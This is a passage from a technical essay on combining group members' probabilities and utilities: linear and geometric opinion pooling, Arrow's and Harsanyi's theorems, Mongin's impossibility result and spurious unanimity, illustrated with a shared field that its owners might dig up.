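Now let every member move all of the orchard's probability to the pond. The group must give the orchard zero, as it would if the members all had the same distribution with a zero there. This leaves

$$f_P(X+Y) + f_M(1 - X - Y) = 1,$$

and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$f_P(X+Y) = f_O(X) + f_P(Y).$$

Setting $Y$ to zero shows that $f_O$ and $f_P$ are the same function, so the group applies one function to every outcome, and that function is additive. A nonnegative additive function must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights sum to 1 because the group must be certain of anything that every member is certain of.

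The proof requires a third outcome to hold fixed, so it doesn't apply when there are only two, and other rules become possible. For example, an odd number of people forecasting a single yes-or-no question could use the median of their probabilities.

The theorem also requires each member's weight to be the same for all events. Ben may be the best judge of the soil and Dora the best judge of whether anyone will dig, but a linear pool cannot give most of the weight to Ben on the first question and to Dora on the second. If the weights vary between events, the combined numbers can violate the axioms of probability.

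One argument for the event-by-event condition is McConway's proof that it is equivalent to requiring that the group's probabilities not change when someone adds events to the list or removes them. The geometric pool fails this test, so whoever draws up the list can influence its forecast. Suppose Ann and Dora merge the pond and the meadow into "no orchard". Ann's forecast becomes 0.6 for the orchard and 0.4 for no orchard, Dora's becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and the geometric pool's probability for the orchard falls from 0.311 to 0.290.

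### Learning before or after pooling

Suppose Ann and Dora hear that the digger is booked, which rules out the meadow. If they have already pooled linearly, the group's probability for the orchard becomes 0.35/0.5, or 0.70. If each updates before pooling, Ann's probability for the orchard becomes 0.75 and Dora's 0.5, which average to 0.625. Someone who controlled the timing of the announcement could choose which number the group used.

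Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the probabilities that Ann and Dora gave to digging, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for their probabilities of an orchard given digging, and $w$ for Ann's weight. The gap between the two answers is

$$\frac{w(1-w)(a_1-a_2)(e_1-e_2)}{we_1+(1-w)e_2},$$

which here is 0.075. It disappears only if one person has all the weight, or if the two agree about the chance of digging, or if they agree about what digging would lead to. Albert Madansky proved this in 1964. Ann and Ben would never have noticed the problem, because both gave digging a probability of 0.8.

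The geometric pool gives the orchard a probability of 0.634 whether the group pools before or after learning the fact. Learning a fact multiplies a person's probability for each outcome by the likelihood of the fact in that outcome, and then rescales. If all the members multiply by the same likelihood $L$, their geometric product is multiplied by $L^{w_1+\dots+w_n}$. The weights sum to 1, so this factor equals $L$, the same factor the group would have used if it had pooled first.

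*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that under certain regularity conditions the geometric pool is the only formula with this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) fully describes the other formulas that have it without those conditions. For example, the weights can depend on the members' initial opinions, as long as the weights don't change when the members learn a shared fact. Dietrich and List consider the assumptions that exclude these variants technical and not compelling in themselves, so the case for the geometric pool is less clear-cut than the case for the linear one.

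With three or more outcomes, a rule that meets the event-by-event and consensus conditions must be a linear pool. A linear pool meets the learning condition only if it gives one member all the weight, so any rule that meets all three conditions makes one member a dictator.

Theorists disagree about which condition to drop. Dietrich argues in *A theory of Bayesian groups* that anyone who accepts Bayesian updating must treat the failure to update properly as "a death penalty for the averaging rule". Elkin and Pettigrew defend averaging with an example of two equally expert racegoers. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. They then read that Sugar won. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so it seems reasonable to give him more weight when pooling their forecasts for today's race.

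A theorem of Howard Raiffa's shows that when a linear pool is updated on evidence, each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the member gave to that evidence. Ann gave digging 0.8 and Dora gave it 0.2, so with equal starting weights their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging their updated forecasts with these weights gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.70, the same answer as pooling first. The linear pool can therefore follow Bayes' rule if its weights can change. Changing the weights is attractive when they measure reliability, but less so when they represent an equal say that the members have promised one another.

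### Private evidence

The learning condition assumes that everyone learns the same fact. If the members have separate evidence, even the consensus condition becomes doubtful. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9, each because private information raised it from a much lower starting point. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the panel's probability should be higher than 0.9.

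The multiplicative pool allows for this by multiplying the members' probabilities without taking roots, which gives every member a weight of 1. Two experts who started at 50% and independently reached 90% have a pooled probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If both had read the same report, multiplying their probabilities would count the report twice. Dietrich and List conclude that the geometric pool suits shared information, the multiplicative pool suits private information, and the linear pool is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence.

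Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, reach a multiplicative rule in a different way. They require that the order in which someone consults several peers not affect that person's final opinions, including those on related matters. Linear and geometric pooling both fail this requirement.

### Agreed independence

Averaging can create a connection between events that no member sees, as it did with Ann's and Ben's opinions on whether the ground drains and whether an orchard would be good. In general, if two people treat $X$ and $Y$ as independent, with probabilities $x_1, y_1$ and $x_2, y_2$, the linear pool's probability for both exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by

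$$w(1-w)(x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2).$$

This is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.09, for Ann, who gave both claims 0.8, and Ben, who gave both 0.2. It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the claims. Elkin and Pettigrew trace this result to work by Robert Laddaga and by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner.

Whether the geometric pool keeps the two claims independent depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list the four combinations of the claims, it gives each of them 0.25, and the claims stay independent. But suppose Ann and Ben would plant only if both claims were true, and they disagree about what they would plant. Ann thinks apples are three times as likely as plums, and Ben thinks the reverse. If we list apples and plums as separate outcomes, the pooled probability that both claims are true falls to 0.224, whereas independence would require 0.233. The disagreement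 about fruit also changes the forecast for drainage. Dietrich and List report that every linear, geometric or multiplicative pool that doesn't simply copy one person's probabilities breaks agreed independence in some cases.

They also doubt that a group should always preserve independence. It seems worth keeping when it reflects how the world works, such as the lack of any causal link between two events, but not when it results from the particular probabilities people happen to assign. The independence condition is therefore the easiest of the four to weaken.

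### Exaggeration

All of this assumes that members report their real opinions. Under the equal-weight linear pool, Ann and Dora together give the orchard a probability of 0.35. If Ann claims to be certain of it, the group's probability rises to 0.55, much closer to her real opinion of 0.6.

*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that changing the formula won't remove the incentive to misreport. The paper calls a rule non-manipulable if nobody can move the group's probability for any event towards their own by misreporting. Such a rule has to satisfy the event-by-event condition, since otherwise a member could shift the group's probability for one event by changing their report about another. Only linear pools satisfy both this condition and consensus, and every linear pool that gives weight to more than one person rewards exaggeration.

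When people use the median to combine their probabilities for a single claim and its negation, no one gains by overstating their view, because this either pushes the median further from that view or leaves it unchanged. With more than two options, however, the medians may not add up to 1. Ann, Ben and Dora's medians for the orchard, the pond and the meadow are each 0.2, which leaves 40% of the probability unassigned.

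Ngo's complaint that members can game an average applies to every pooling rule that combines reports and respects consensus. Dietrich and List point out that members who can manipulate the result may have no motive to do so, and that manipulating it requires knowing what the others will report. Betting adds a cost to exaggeration, but that cost comes from settling the bets, not from the pooling formula.

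### From yes-or-no judgements to Arrow's theorem

Averaging can also fail when only certain probabilities are allowed. If the members and the group must all state their probabilities in whole tenths, the group can't report the average of 0.1 and 0.2. Wagner describes a theorem he proved with Mark Shattuck for any such finite scale. With three or more outcomes, the only rules that treat outcomes separately either copy one member or return the same distribution whatever the members think. Adding the consensus condition leaves only the rules that copy one member.

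The coarsest probability scale has only 0 and 1, so each person either accepts or rejects every claim. One of the best-known problems about combining values is a special case of combining such judgements.

Suppose Cara joins the vote on Ann and Ben's field, with the same tastes she has for her own. Ann ranks orchard, meadow, pond. Ben ranks meadow, pond, orchard. Cara ranks pond, orchard, meadow.

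| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard is better than meadow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Meadow is better than pond | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pond is better than orchard | no | yes | yes | yes |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how the members rank those two, and that the group prefer one option to another whenever every member does. The only rules that meet these conditions always copy the same member's ranking.

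Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derive this from a theorem about judgements in general. They consider a group that combines its members' judgements to accept or reject each of several logically connected claims. The rule for combining them must work for any consistent and complete individual judgements and produce consistent and complete group judgements. The group's verdict on a claim must depend only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and the group must accept any claim that all members accept. If the claims are connected tightly enough, only a dictatorship meets these requirements.

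The theorem can be applied to preferences by translating a ranking into claims of the form "$x$ is better than $y$" and adding the logical rules of a strict ranking: if $x$ is better than $y$, then $y$ isn't better than $x$; if $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, then $x$ is better than $z$; and of any two options, one is better. Every ranking then corresponds to exactly one consistent and complete set of judgements. Arrow's conditions become the theorem's conditions on judgements, and with three or more options the claims are connected tightly enough for the theorem to apply.

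The table shows the main step of the proof. Suppose the group accepts any claim that at least two of its three members accept. Ann and Cara accept that the orchard is better than the meadow, and Ann and Ben accept that the meadow is better than the pond, so the group must accept both claims. To be consistent, it must then accept that the orchard is better than the pond, which only Ann believes. Since the group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts it, the group must accept this claim whenever Ann alone does, whatever anyone thinks about the other claims.

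Ann's power to decide one pair extends to other pairs. Suppose everyone prefers the pond to the meadow, Ann puts the orchard above both, and the others put it below both. The group accepts "orchard over pond" because Ann does and "pond over meadow" because everyone does. It must therefore accept "orchard over meadow", although only Ann does. Repeating the argument shows that she decides every pair. In larger groups, the same reasoning shows that smaller and smaller coalitions can win, until a single member is left who belongs to every winning coalition.

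This result doesn't apply to probabilities, because the group doesn't have to accept or reject each claim. If we average the yeses and noes in the table, each claim gets a probability of 2/3. These probabilities are coherent, since someone who thought that one of the three rankings was correct but had no idea which would assign them. However, the probabilities alone don't determine whether the group should dig.

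The translation from preferences to judgements also discards information. Dietrich and List note that it covers only rankings, not strengths of preference, so Ben's 8 for the meadow would count the same as a 5.1. They also acknowledge the objection that a preference may be a desire rather than a belief about what is better. One of their replies is to read each claim as "the group prefers $x$ to $y$" and to let the members desire it instead of believing it. The theorem then combines desires directly, without turning them into beliefs.

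### Which conditions suit shouldness

The event-by-event condition loses much of its democratic appeal when the measure being pooled is $Q$, because a person's shouldness for one outcome already depends on how they feel about the others. Ann's shouldness for the orchard is 0.84, but it would fall to 0.70 if she came to like the meadow as much as Ben does, raising its utility from 3 to 8, even if she liked the orchard as much as ever. The group's view of digging still shouldn't depend on whether somebody lists the orchard and the pond separately, so the equivalent requirement about merging outcomes remains attractive and favours the linear pool.

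The learning condition needs more care. Ben's shouldness is 0.08 for the orchard, 0.6 for the pond and 0.32 for the meadow, so digging has a shouldness of 0.88 for Ann and 0.68 for Ben. If they pool linearly with equal weights and then learn that digging will go ahead, Raiffa's formula raises Ann's weight to 0.56 and lowers Ben's to 0.44. This looks like favouritism, because the news is good for Ann and bad for Ben, and neither forecast it better.

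The shift in weights corrects for a change of units. When Ann and Ben condition on digging, each rescales the remaining utilities to average 1. This shrinks Ann's utilities and stretches Ben's, because Ben has lost his favourite outcome. The new weights exactly cancel this effect. With equal weights, Ben's preference for the pond would count for more simply because of that loss. For $Q$, a linear pool with moving weights therefore preserves whatever interpersonal comparison the group began with.

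This defence is incomplete when the members disagree about the chance of the evidence. Some of the weight then moves to the better forecaster, because shouldness depends partly on probability. Dora's failure to predict the digging is a reason to trust her forecasts less, but not to care less about what she wants. The geometric pool doesn't move weights, because changes of unit cancel when it rescales. However, merging outcomes still changes its results.

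Preserving agreed independence makes little sense for $Q$. Raising all of someone's utilities by a constant mixes probability into their shouldness, and mixing usually destroys independence, as averaging did for Ann and Ben. Two events can therefore be independent under Ann's $Q$ with one zero point for utility and dependent with another, even though her preferences are the same. The choice of zero point is arbitrary, so a group has no reason to preserve independence that depends on it.

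Consensus is harder to give up, and the argument from private evidence has less force here. If two people love the meadow equally, the group has no reason to love it more than either of them does. But people who agree about $Q$ can still have different values. Suppose Ann and Ben both give the orchard a shouldness of 0.5, while Ann gives it a probability of 0.6 and Ben a probability of 0.3. Ann would be disappointed to get an orchard and Ben would be delighted. Their equal shouldness would reflect a shared preference only if they also agreed about $P$.

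## How does Harsanyi's theorem combine values, and what happens when beliefs differ?

The unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition, requires a group to be indifferent between two options if every member is, and to prefer one option if some members prefer it and nobody prefers the other. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if the members agree on every probability, a group that maximises expected utility and meets this condition must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members disagree about probabilities, the same condition leads to a contradiction.

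### The theorem and its weights

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem for lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose that each member's preferences over lotteries maximise expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the unanimity condition holds. Then the group's utility is

$$W = a_1U_1 + \dots + a_nU_n + b,$$

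with positive weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Harsanyi's original version used only the part of the condition about indifference, which allows weights of any sign.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show that the proof for two people needs very little mathematics. To adapt it to Ann and Ben, suppose they put a fence down the middle of the field and each cares only about their own half. We rescale their utilities to run from 0 for the worst use of the land to 1 for the best. Ann's become 0 for a pond, 1/3 for a meadow and 1 for an orchard, and Ben's become 0 for an orchard, 1/2 for a pond and 1 for a meadow. Let $W(a,b)$ be the group's utility when Ann's half is worth $a$ to her and Ben's half is worth $b$ to him, with $W(0,0) = 0$. We want to find $W(1/3, 1/2)$, the group's utility if Ann gets a meadow and Ben gets a pond.

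1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her meadow and Ben his pond, and tails gives both of them their worst outcome. In the other, heads gives Ann her meadow and Ben his worst outcome, and tails gives Ann her worst outcome and Ben his pond. Each person faces the same odds either way, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too.
2. The two tosses therefore have the same expected utility for the group. Cancelling the halves gives $W(1/3, 1/2) = W(1/3, 0) + W(0, 1/2)$.
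3. Ann is indifferent between a meadow and a one-third chance of an orchard with a pond otherwise. If Ben's half stays the same, the group must be indifferent as well, so $W(1/3,0) = \tfrac13 W(1,0)$. Similarly, $W(0,1/2) = \tfrac12 W(0,1)$.
4. The answer is $\tfrac13 w_A + \tfrac12 w_B$, where $w_A = W(1,0)$ and $w_B = W(0,1)$.

The fence matters because the proof assumes that every combination of Ann's and Ben's outcomes is possible. Harsanyi made the same assumption in his own proof but didn't state it until 1992. Later proofs don't require it, but without it the weights may not be unique.

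Ann's weight is the group's utility for giving Ann her best outcome and Ben his worst, and the theorem doesn't determine that utility. Suppose Ann and Ben take down the fence and both accept the averaged forecast. Under that forecast, digging raises Ann's original utility by 1 unit and lowers Ben's by 4.5. The group should then dig only if a unit of Ann's utility counts more than 4.5 times as much as a unit of Ben's.

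Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem presupposes or implies interpersonal comparisons of utility. Broome held that it presupposes them, and Jeffrey held that they follow from it once we have a fair group ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with a third view, that it does neither, because the sum adds up amounts of the group's utility. Harsanyi argued that a rational and impartial person must act as if they compared people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when they have too little evidence to do so objectively. This analogy is close to the claim in the reply to Ngo that priors are as incomparable as values.

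The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. They come from choices between gambles, so they also reflect how people feel about risk. If utility grows like the square root of well-being, for example, the theorem still applies, but the sum is of square roots of well-being rather than well-being itself. Maximising that sum favours people who are badly off.

### Ngo's cake

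Ngo argued that a weighted sum is too inflexible for a coalition, using the example of dividing a cake. Suppose Ann and Ben each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If Ann's share is $x$ and Ben gets the rest, the group's utility is $w_Ax + w_B(1-x)$, which is highest when the person with the larger weight gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same group utility, so a tiny incentive could move all of the cake from one person to the other.

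An expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, even when tossing a coin might seem fairer. The loser of the toss would also have a strong incentive to break the deal. Ngo pointed out that a weighted average of Ann's and Ben's utilities cannot include fairness between them as an extra value, though they might want their coalition to value it.

One commenter replied that people with truly linear utilities would not mind such lopsided results, because they would happily trade a sure amount of cake for slightly more than twice as much in half of all cases and none in the rest. For example, suppose that on half of all days an hour's baking makes three slices of the kind Ann likes or two of the kind Ben likes, and on the other days it makes two of Ann's kind or three of Ben's. A group that weights Ann and Ben equally always bakes for whoever would get more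 slices that day, so each person averages 1.5 slices a day. If they split the hour equally, each would average only 1.25, so both prefer the lopsided rule before they know which kind of day it will be.

With diminishing returns, the group would share each cake anyway. If utility is the square root of the amount of cake, the group would split each cake in half under equal weights and 80 to 20 under weights of two to one.

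Another commenter argued that Ann and Ben should want an efficient agreement, meaning that no change could help one of them without hurting the other. *A fungibility theorem* proves that, under a convexity condition, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities with non-negative weights. We can plot each policy as a point, with Ann's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. If they can randomise between policies, the points form a region without dents. An efficient policy lies on the region's upper edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

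For the cake, that edge is a straight line, so an equal division is efficient but no choice of weights makes it the only optimum. The commenter suggested tossing a coin in such cases to decide which maximiser to become.

Ngo agreed about the ideal case, but doubted that members could trust one another enough to reach it. An efficient merger might put Ann in charge on the understanding that she would take Ben's utility into account, but Ben couldn't hold her to it. Ngo compared this with countries that accept some inefficiency from democratic competition in return for trust. Harsanyi's theorem describes the preferences a group should have and doesn't address this enforcement problem.

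### Why different forecasts cause a contradiction

Ann and Ben can reach an efficient agreement without sharing a forecast, since each can calculate expected utility using their own. But if their forecasts differ, the weighted sum of their expected utilities no longer describes a group with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities.

If they dig, Ann gives the ground a probability of 0.75 of draining and Ben gives it 0.25. Consider any plan that leads to outcome $x$ if the ground drains and $y$ if it holds water. The weighted sum of their expected utilities, arranged by what the ground does, is

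$$\underbrace{0.75\,w_A u_A(x) + 0.25\,w_B u_B(x)}_{\text{drains}} + \underbrace{0.25\,w_A u_A(y) + 0.75\,w_B u_B(y)}_{\text{holds water}}.$$

With equal weights, Ann's tastes count three times as much as Ben's if the ground drains and a third as much if it doesn't. A group with a single utility function would have to give their tastes the same relative weight in both cases. Unless Ben's utilities are Ann's rescaled, shifted or reversed, this requires the ratio of Ann's probability to Ben's to be the same in both cases. Since each person's probabilities sum to 1, their forecasts must then be identical.

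Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general version in Savage's theory of preferences over gambles, assuming that the group obeys the same axioms as its members. Under the full unanimity condition and some technical restrictions, no suitable group preference exists unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities. A weaker condition, which applies only when every member strictly prefers one option, allows only dictatorships, in which the group copies one member's probabilities or utilities. Without the technical restrictions, there can be exceptions in larger groups if some members' probabilities or utilities are combinations of other members'.

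Mongin's theorem allows two familiar cases. If everyone has the same probabilities, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum, and if everyone has the same utilities, it is the linear pool.

Hylland and Zeckhauser had already reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required the rule for beliefs to preserve unanimous opinions, and the whole procedure to satisfy the unanimity condition on preferences. Only dictatorial rules for beliefs meet these requirements. Broome later found a related conflict in Jeffrey's theory.

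Relaxing the standards of rationality doesn't do much to avoid the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato report that it survives even if we replace Savage's central axiom with the much weaker rule that an option with a better outcome in every state is better overall. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each have a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It finds that a version of the unanimity condition can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes even when everyone has the same set of distributions.

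Another solution is to let the group's utility for an orchard depend on whether the ground drained. Ann's tastes could then count for more in one case than in the other. Andrew Critch's theorem on shifting weights develops this idea. But the group's preferences would no longer determine its probabilities, for much the same reason that Cara's preferences didn't determine hers.

### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the contradiction on the unanimity condition itself. They imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man gives winning a utility of 1, no duel a utility of 0, and losing, which is fatal, a utility of −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability $p$ expects

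$$p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$$

from fighting, so he prefers to fight if $p$ is above 5/6. In the example, each man is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore want the duel, and the unanimity condition tells society to prefer it too.

They can't both be right, since their probabilities of winning should sum to 1. If society averages their beliefs, it gives each man a 50% chance, and the duel has an expected utility of −2 for both. The expected utility is negative for both under any compromise that gives each man less than a 5/6 chance of winning. If the two men were even more confident, society could choose a more extreme compromise, but larger penalties for losing would recreate the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser require the group to form its beliefs without considering anyone's values, so it can't adjust its forecast to avoid such cases.

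Ann and Ben can be in the same position. Suppose they have decided to dig and must choose between two plans. One is to work with the ground, planting an orchard if it drains and keeping a pond if it holds water. The other is to work against the ground, lining the hole to make a pond if it drains and pumping it dry for an orchard if it doesn't. The council offers a small grant for working against the ground, worth 0.1 units of utility to each of them.

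| Expected utility | With the ground | Against the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, on her own forecast | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ben, on his own forecast | 4.25 | 2.85 |
| Ann, on the averaged forecast | 4 | 4.1 |
| Ben, on the averaged forecast | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Ann and Ben both want to work with the ground, Ann because she expects an orchard and Ben because he expects a pond. Under the averaged forecast, working against the ground is slightly better for both of them, so the group chooses that option whatever their weights.

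In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin names this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", where people agree on what to do but not on their reasons. He shows that it is common in Savage's theory. If two people have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, we can construct infinitely many cases. The impossibility proof also depends on applying the unanimity condition to at least one such case.

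### Unanimity where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues propose to fix this by applying the unanimity condition only to options for which the members agree on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. The condition no longer applies to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

If events can be divided as finely as we like, this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are both linear combinations of the members', with the probability coefficients summing to 1. The coefficients can be negative unless we add stronger conditions. The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the options whose probabilities everyone accepts. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition does not involve events whose probabilities the members dispute.

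The proof begins with an event $E$ to which every member gives a probability of 1/2, and two outcomes, one of which the group prefers. One option gives the preferred outcome if $E$ happens and the other if it doesn't, and a second option does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between these options, so the group must be too, which means it also gives $E$ a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose that each member thinks $E$ and $F$ are equally likely, though different members may give them different probabilities. We can construct an event $G$ whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between the probability of $E$ and the probability that $F$ doesn't happen. Every member then gives $G$ a probability of 1/2, so the group must too. If the group thought $E$ was more likely than $F$, it would give $G$ a probability greater than 1/2.

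The group's probabilities therefore meet the event-by-event condition, so they are a linear pool here too. Ann and Ben's original rule, which averages their forecasts and adds their utilities, is one of the rules that meet the restricted condition.

The restricted condition still doesn't determine the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives axioms under which the group averages everyone's beliefs and adds their utilities after rescaling them to the same range. Ann's utilities run from 1 to 7 and Ben's from 2 to 8, so their ranges are already equal, and the group leaves the field alone. Multiplying Ann's utilities by five wouldn't change the result, but the result does depend on which outcomes are possible. If the field could also become a rubbish dump, which Ann rated at −23, her range would grow from 6 to 30, and her preference for an orchard over a meadow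 would count for a fifth as much.

### Whether spurious agreement should count

Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to prefer the same thing. The observer has to consider people's reasons, which conflict in cases of spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. Some hope it will bring in enough goods and people to end their old way of life. Others want it because they expect it to add only a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to fund the bridge.

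Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. People who trade because they like different things can both gain, but if they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. Under the paper's condition, a unanimous preference counts only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. No such belief exists for the duel, since it would have to give each man more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

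Most trades on a prediction market would fail this test too. If Ben buys a pond share from Ann for 40 cents, each expects to make 20 cents, but no single probability would make the trade profitable for both. The accuracy of the prices is therefore a better argument for letting people bet than the gains the traders expect.

Agreement can also mislead when beliefs appear to match. To adapt an example from Mongin and Pivato, suppose a pipe runs under the left, middle or right of the field. Ann and Ben start with the same probabilities. Ann then learns privately that the pipe isn't on the right, and Ben learns privately that it isn't on the left.

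| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann's new probability | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben's new probability | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both are now 96% sure that the pipe isn't in the middle, so they agree to dig in the middle. A unanimity condition restricted to agreed probabilities supports this decision, as does the averaged forecast. But their combined evidence proves that the pipe is in the middle. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that anyone who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted condition could also see which possibilities each had ruled out and combine their information. In a similar example of Mongin's, the mistake disappears once the two people hear each other's opinions and update on them.

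Defenders of the full condition doubt that we can separate agreement about outcomes from agreement about prospects. Mongin and Pivato credit Hild, Jeffrey and Risse with the point that an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. Ann and Ben might both want an orchard, Ann because she thinks it will attract birds and Ben because he thinks it will keep them away. An observer who discounts spurious agreement would have to discount this too, and an even more detailed description might reveal more disagreements. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which an observer who judges only by outcomes keeps switching between two options as the description becomes more detailed.

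It is also harder for a coalition than for a government to discount its members' agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that it should stop them. A government can act on that distinction because it has to form its own view of what is good for its citizens. Ann and Ben have no authority above them. If their aggregation rule required them to work against the ground, both would want to ignore it, and nobody else would have a reason to enforce it. They could hire a surveyor first, but whatever the surveyor found, one of them would then want to work with the ground and the other against it.

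## Does pooling the two measures separately give sensible group preferences?

The reply to Ngo proposed that a group combine its members' probabilities in one market and their shouldness in another, then divide one result by the other. Even if both markets pooled opinions perfectly, the members might not accept the resulting preferences. Nobody seems to have published a full test of this. The results below are short, unpublished calculations, except where a theorem is credited to someone.

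### When everyone has the same forecast

Suppose all the members accept one forecast $p$. Person $i$ has utilities $u_i$, shifted to be positive, with an average of $m_i$ under that forecast, so their shouldness for an outcome is $p(x)u_i(x)/m_i$. If we pool shouldness linearly with weights $w_i$ and divide by $p$, the group's utility for the outcome is

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{m_i}\,u_i(x).$$

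This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, so the group meets the unanimity condition. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, but here they come from the rescaling, which measures each person's utility in units of their own average. With equal pool weights, the distance from Ann's zero to her average outcome counts as much as the distance from Ben's zero to his, which is an interpersonal comparison that nobody made deliberately.

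Suppose the orchard, the pond and the meadow are equally likely, and Ann and Ben have new utilities.

| | Orchard | Pond | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group's utility | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ann's utility with 10 added | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Group's utility after the change | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.96 |

Adding 10 to all of Ann's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but the orchard drops from first to last in the group ranking. Her average utility rises from 2 to 12, so her rescaled preference for the orchard over the pond shrinks from 1.5 to 0.25, while Ben's rescaled preference for the pond stays at 1. Adding any number greater than 1 would have put the pond ahead of the orchard.

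If Ann may choose her own zero, she'll put it at her worst outcome, because that makes her average as small and her differences as large as possible. The group could make this the rule for everybody, and then the orchard wins by 1.5 to 1. But it could equally adopt Brandl's rule and rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, and then the orchard and the pond tie. To choose between these rules, the group must still decide how much Ann's orchard matters compared with Ben's pond, which the two measures don't determine.

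The weights also depend on the forecast. Suppose Ann and Ben (with the utilities in the top half of the table) both learn that the orchard is 80% likely and the other two outcomes 10% each. Ann's average rises to 3.4 and Ben's falls to 1.3. If they now pool again with equal weights, the orchard scores 0.97 and the pond 1.30, so news about probabilities alone has changed which outcome the group prefers. The group avoids this if it pools once and then updates only the pooled measures, instead of pooling the members' current numbers again, because the shifting weights in Raiffa's formula then preserve the original comparison.

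### Multiplying instead of averaging

Geometric pooling behaves quite differently. If the group pools both measures geometrically with the same weights, each person's probability for an outcome appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_i \left(P_i(x)\,u_i(x)\right)^{w_i}}{\prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i}} = \prod_i u_i(x)^{w_i}.$$

The group's utility for an outcome is therefore a weighted product of the members' utilities, even if their forecasts differ. Each member's unit of utility also cancels out, so a change in the forecast doesn't alter how much Ann counts relative to Ben.

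This rule also has the flexibility that Ngo found lacking in weighted sums. If Ann gets a share $x$ of the cake and Ben gets the rest, the product $x^{w}(1-x)^{1-w}$ is largest when $x = w$. Equal weights divide the cake in half, and weights of two to one in Ann's favor give her two-thirds.

The choice of zero point still affects the ranking. With equal weights, the products for the orchard, pond and meadow in the table are 4, 3 and 2, so the orchard ranks first. If Ann adds 10 to each of her numbers, the products become 14, 33 and 22, and the orchard is last again. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that also multiplies utilities, with each person's zero set at what they would get without a deal. That works for options that everybody prefers to no deal. But if no deal means a meadow, Ben's utility for the orchard is negative, so he has no positive shouldness to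 multiply.

A product also breaks the unanimity condition when people agree about the facts. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely, Ann's utilities are 9, 1 and 4, and Ben's are 1, 9 and 4. Digging gives each of them an expected utility of 5, against 4 for the meadow, so both want to dig. The square roots of the products are 3, 3 and 4, so the group leaves the field alone. Multiplying lowers the group's utility for the orchard and the pond because each favors one person, but it doesn't account for the even chance each person had of being the one favored.

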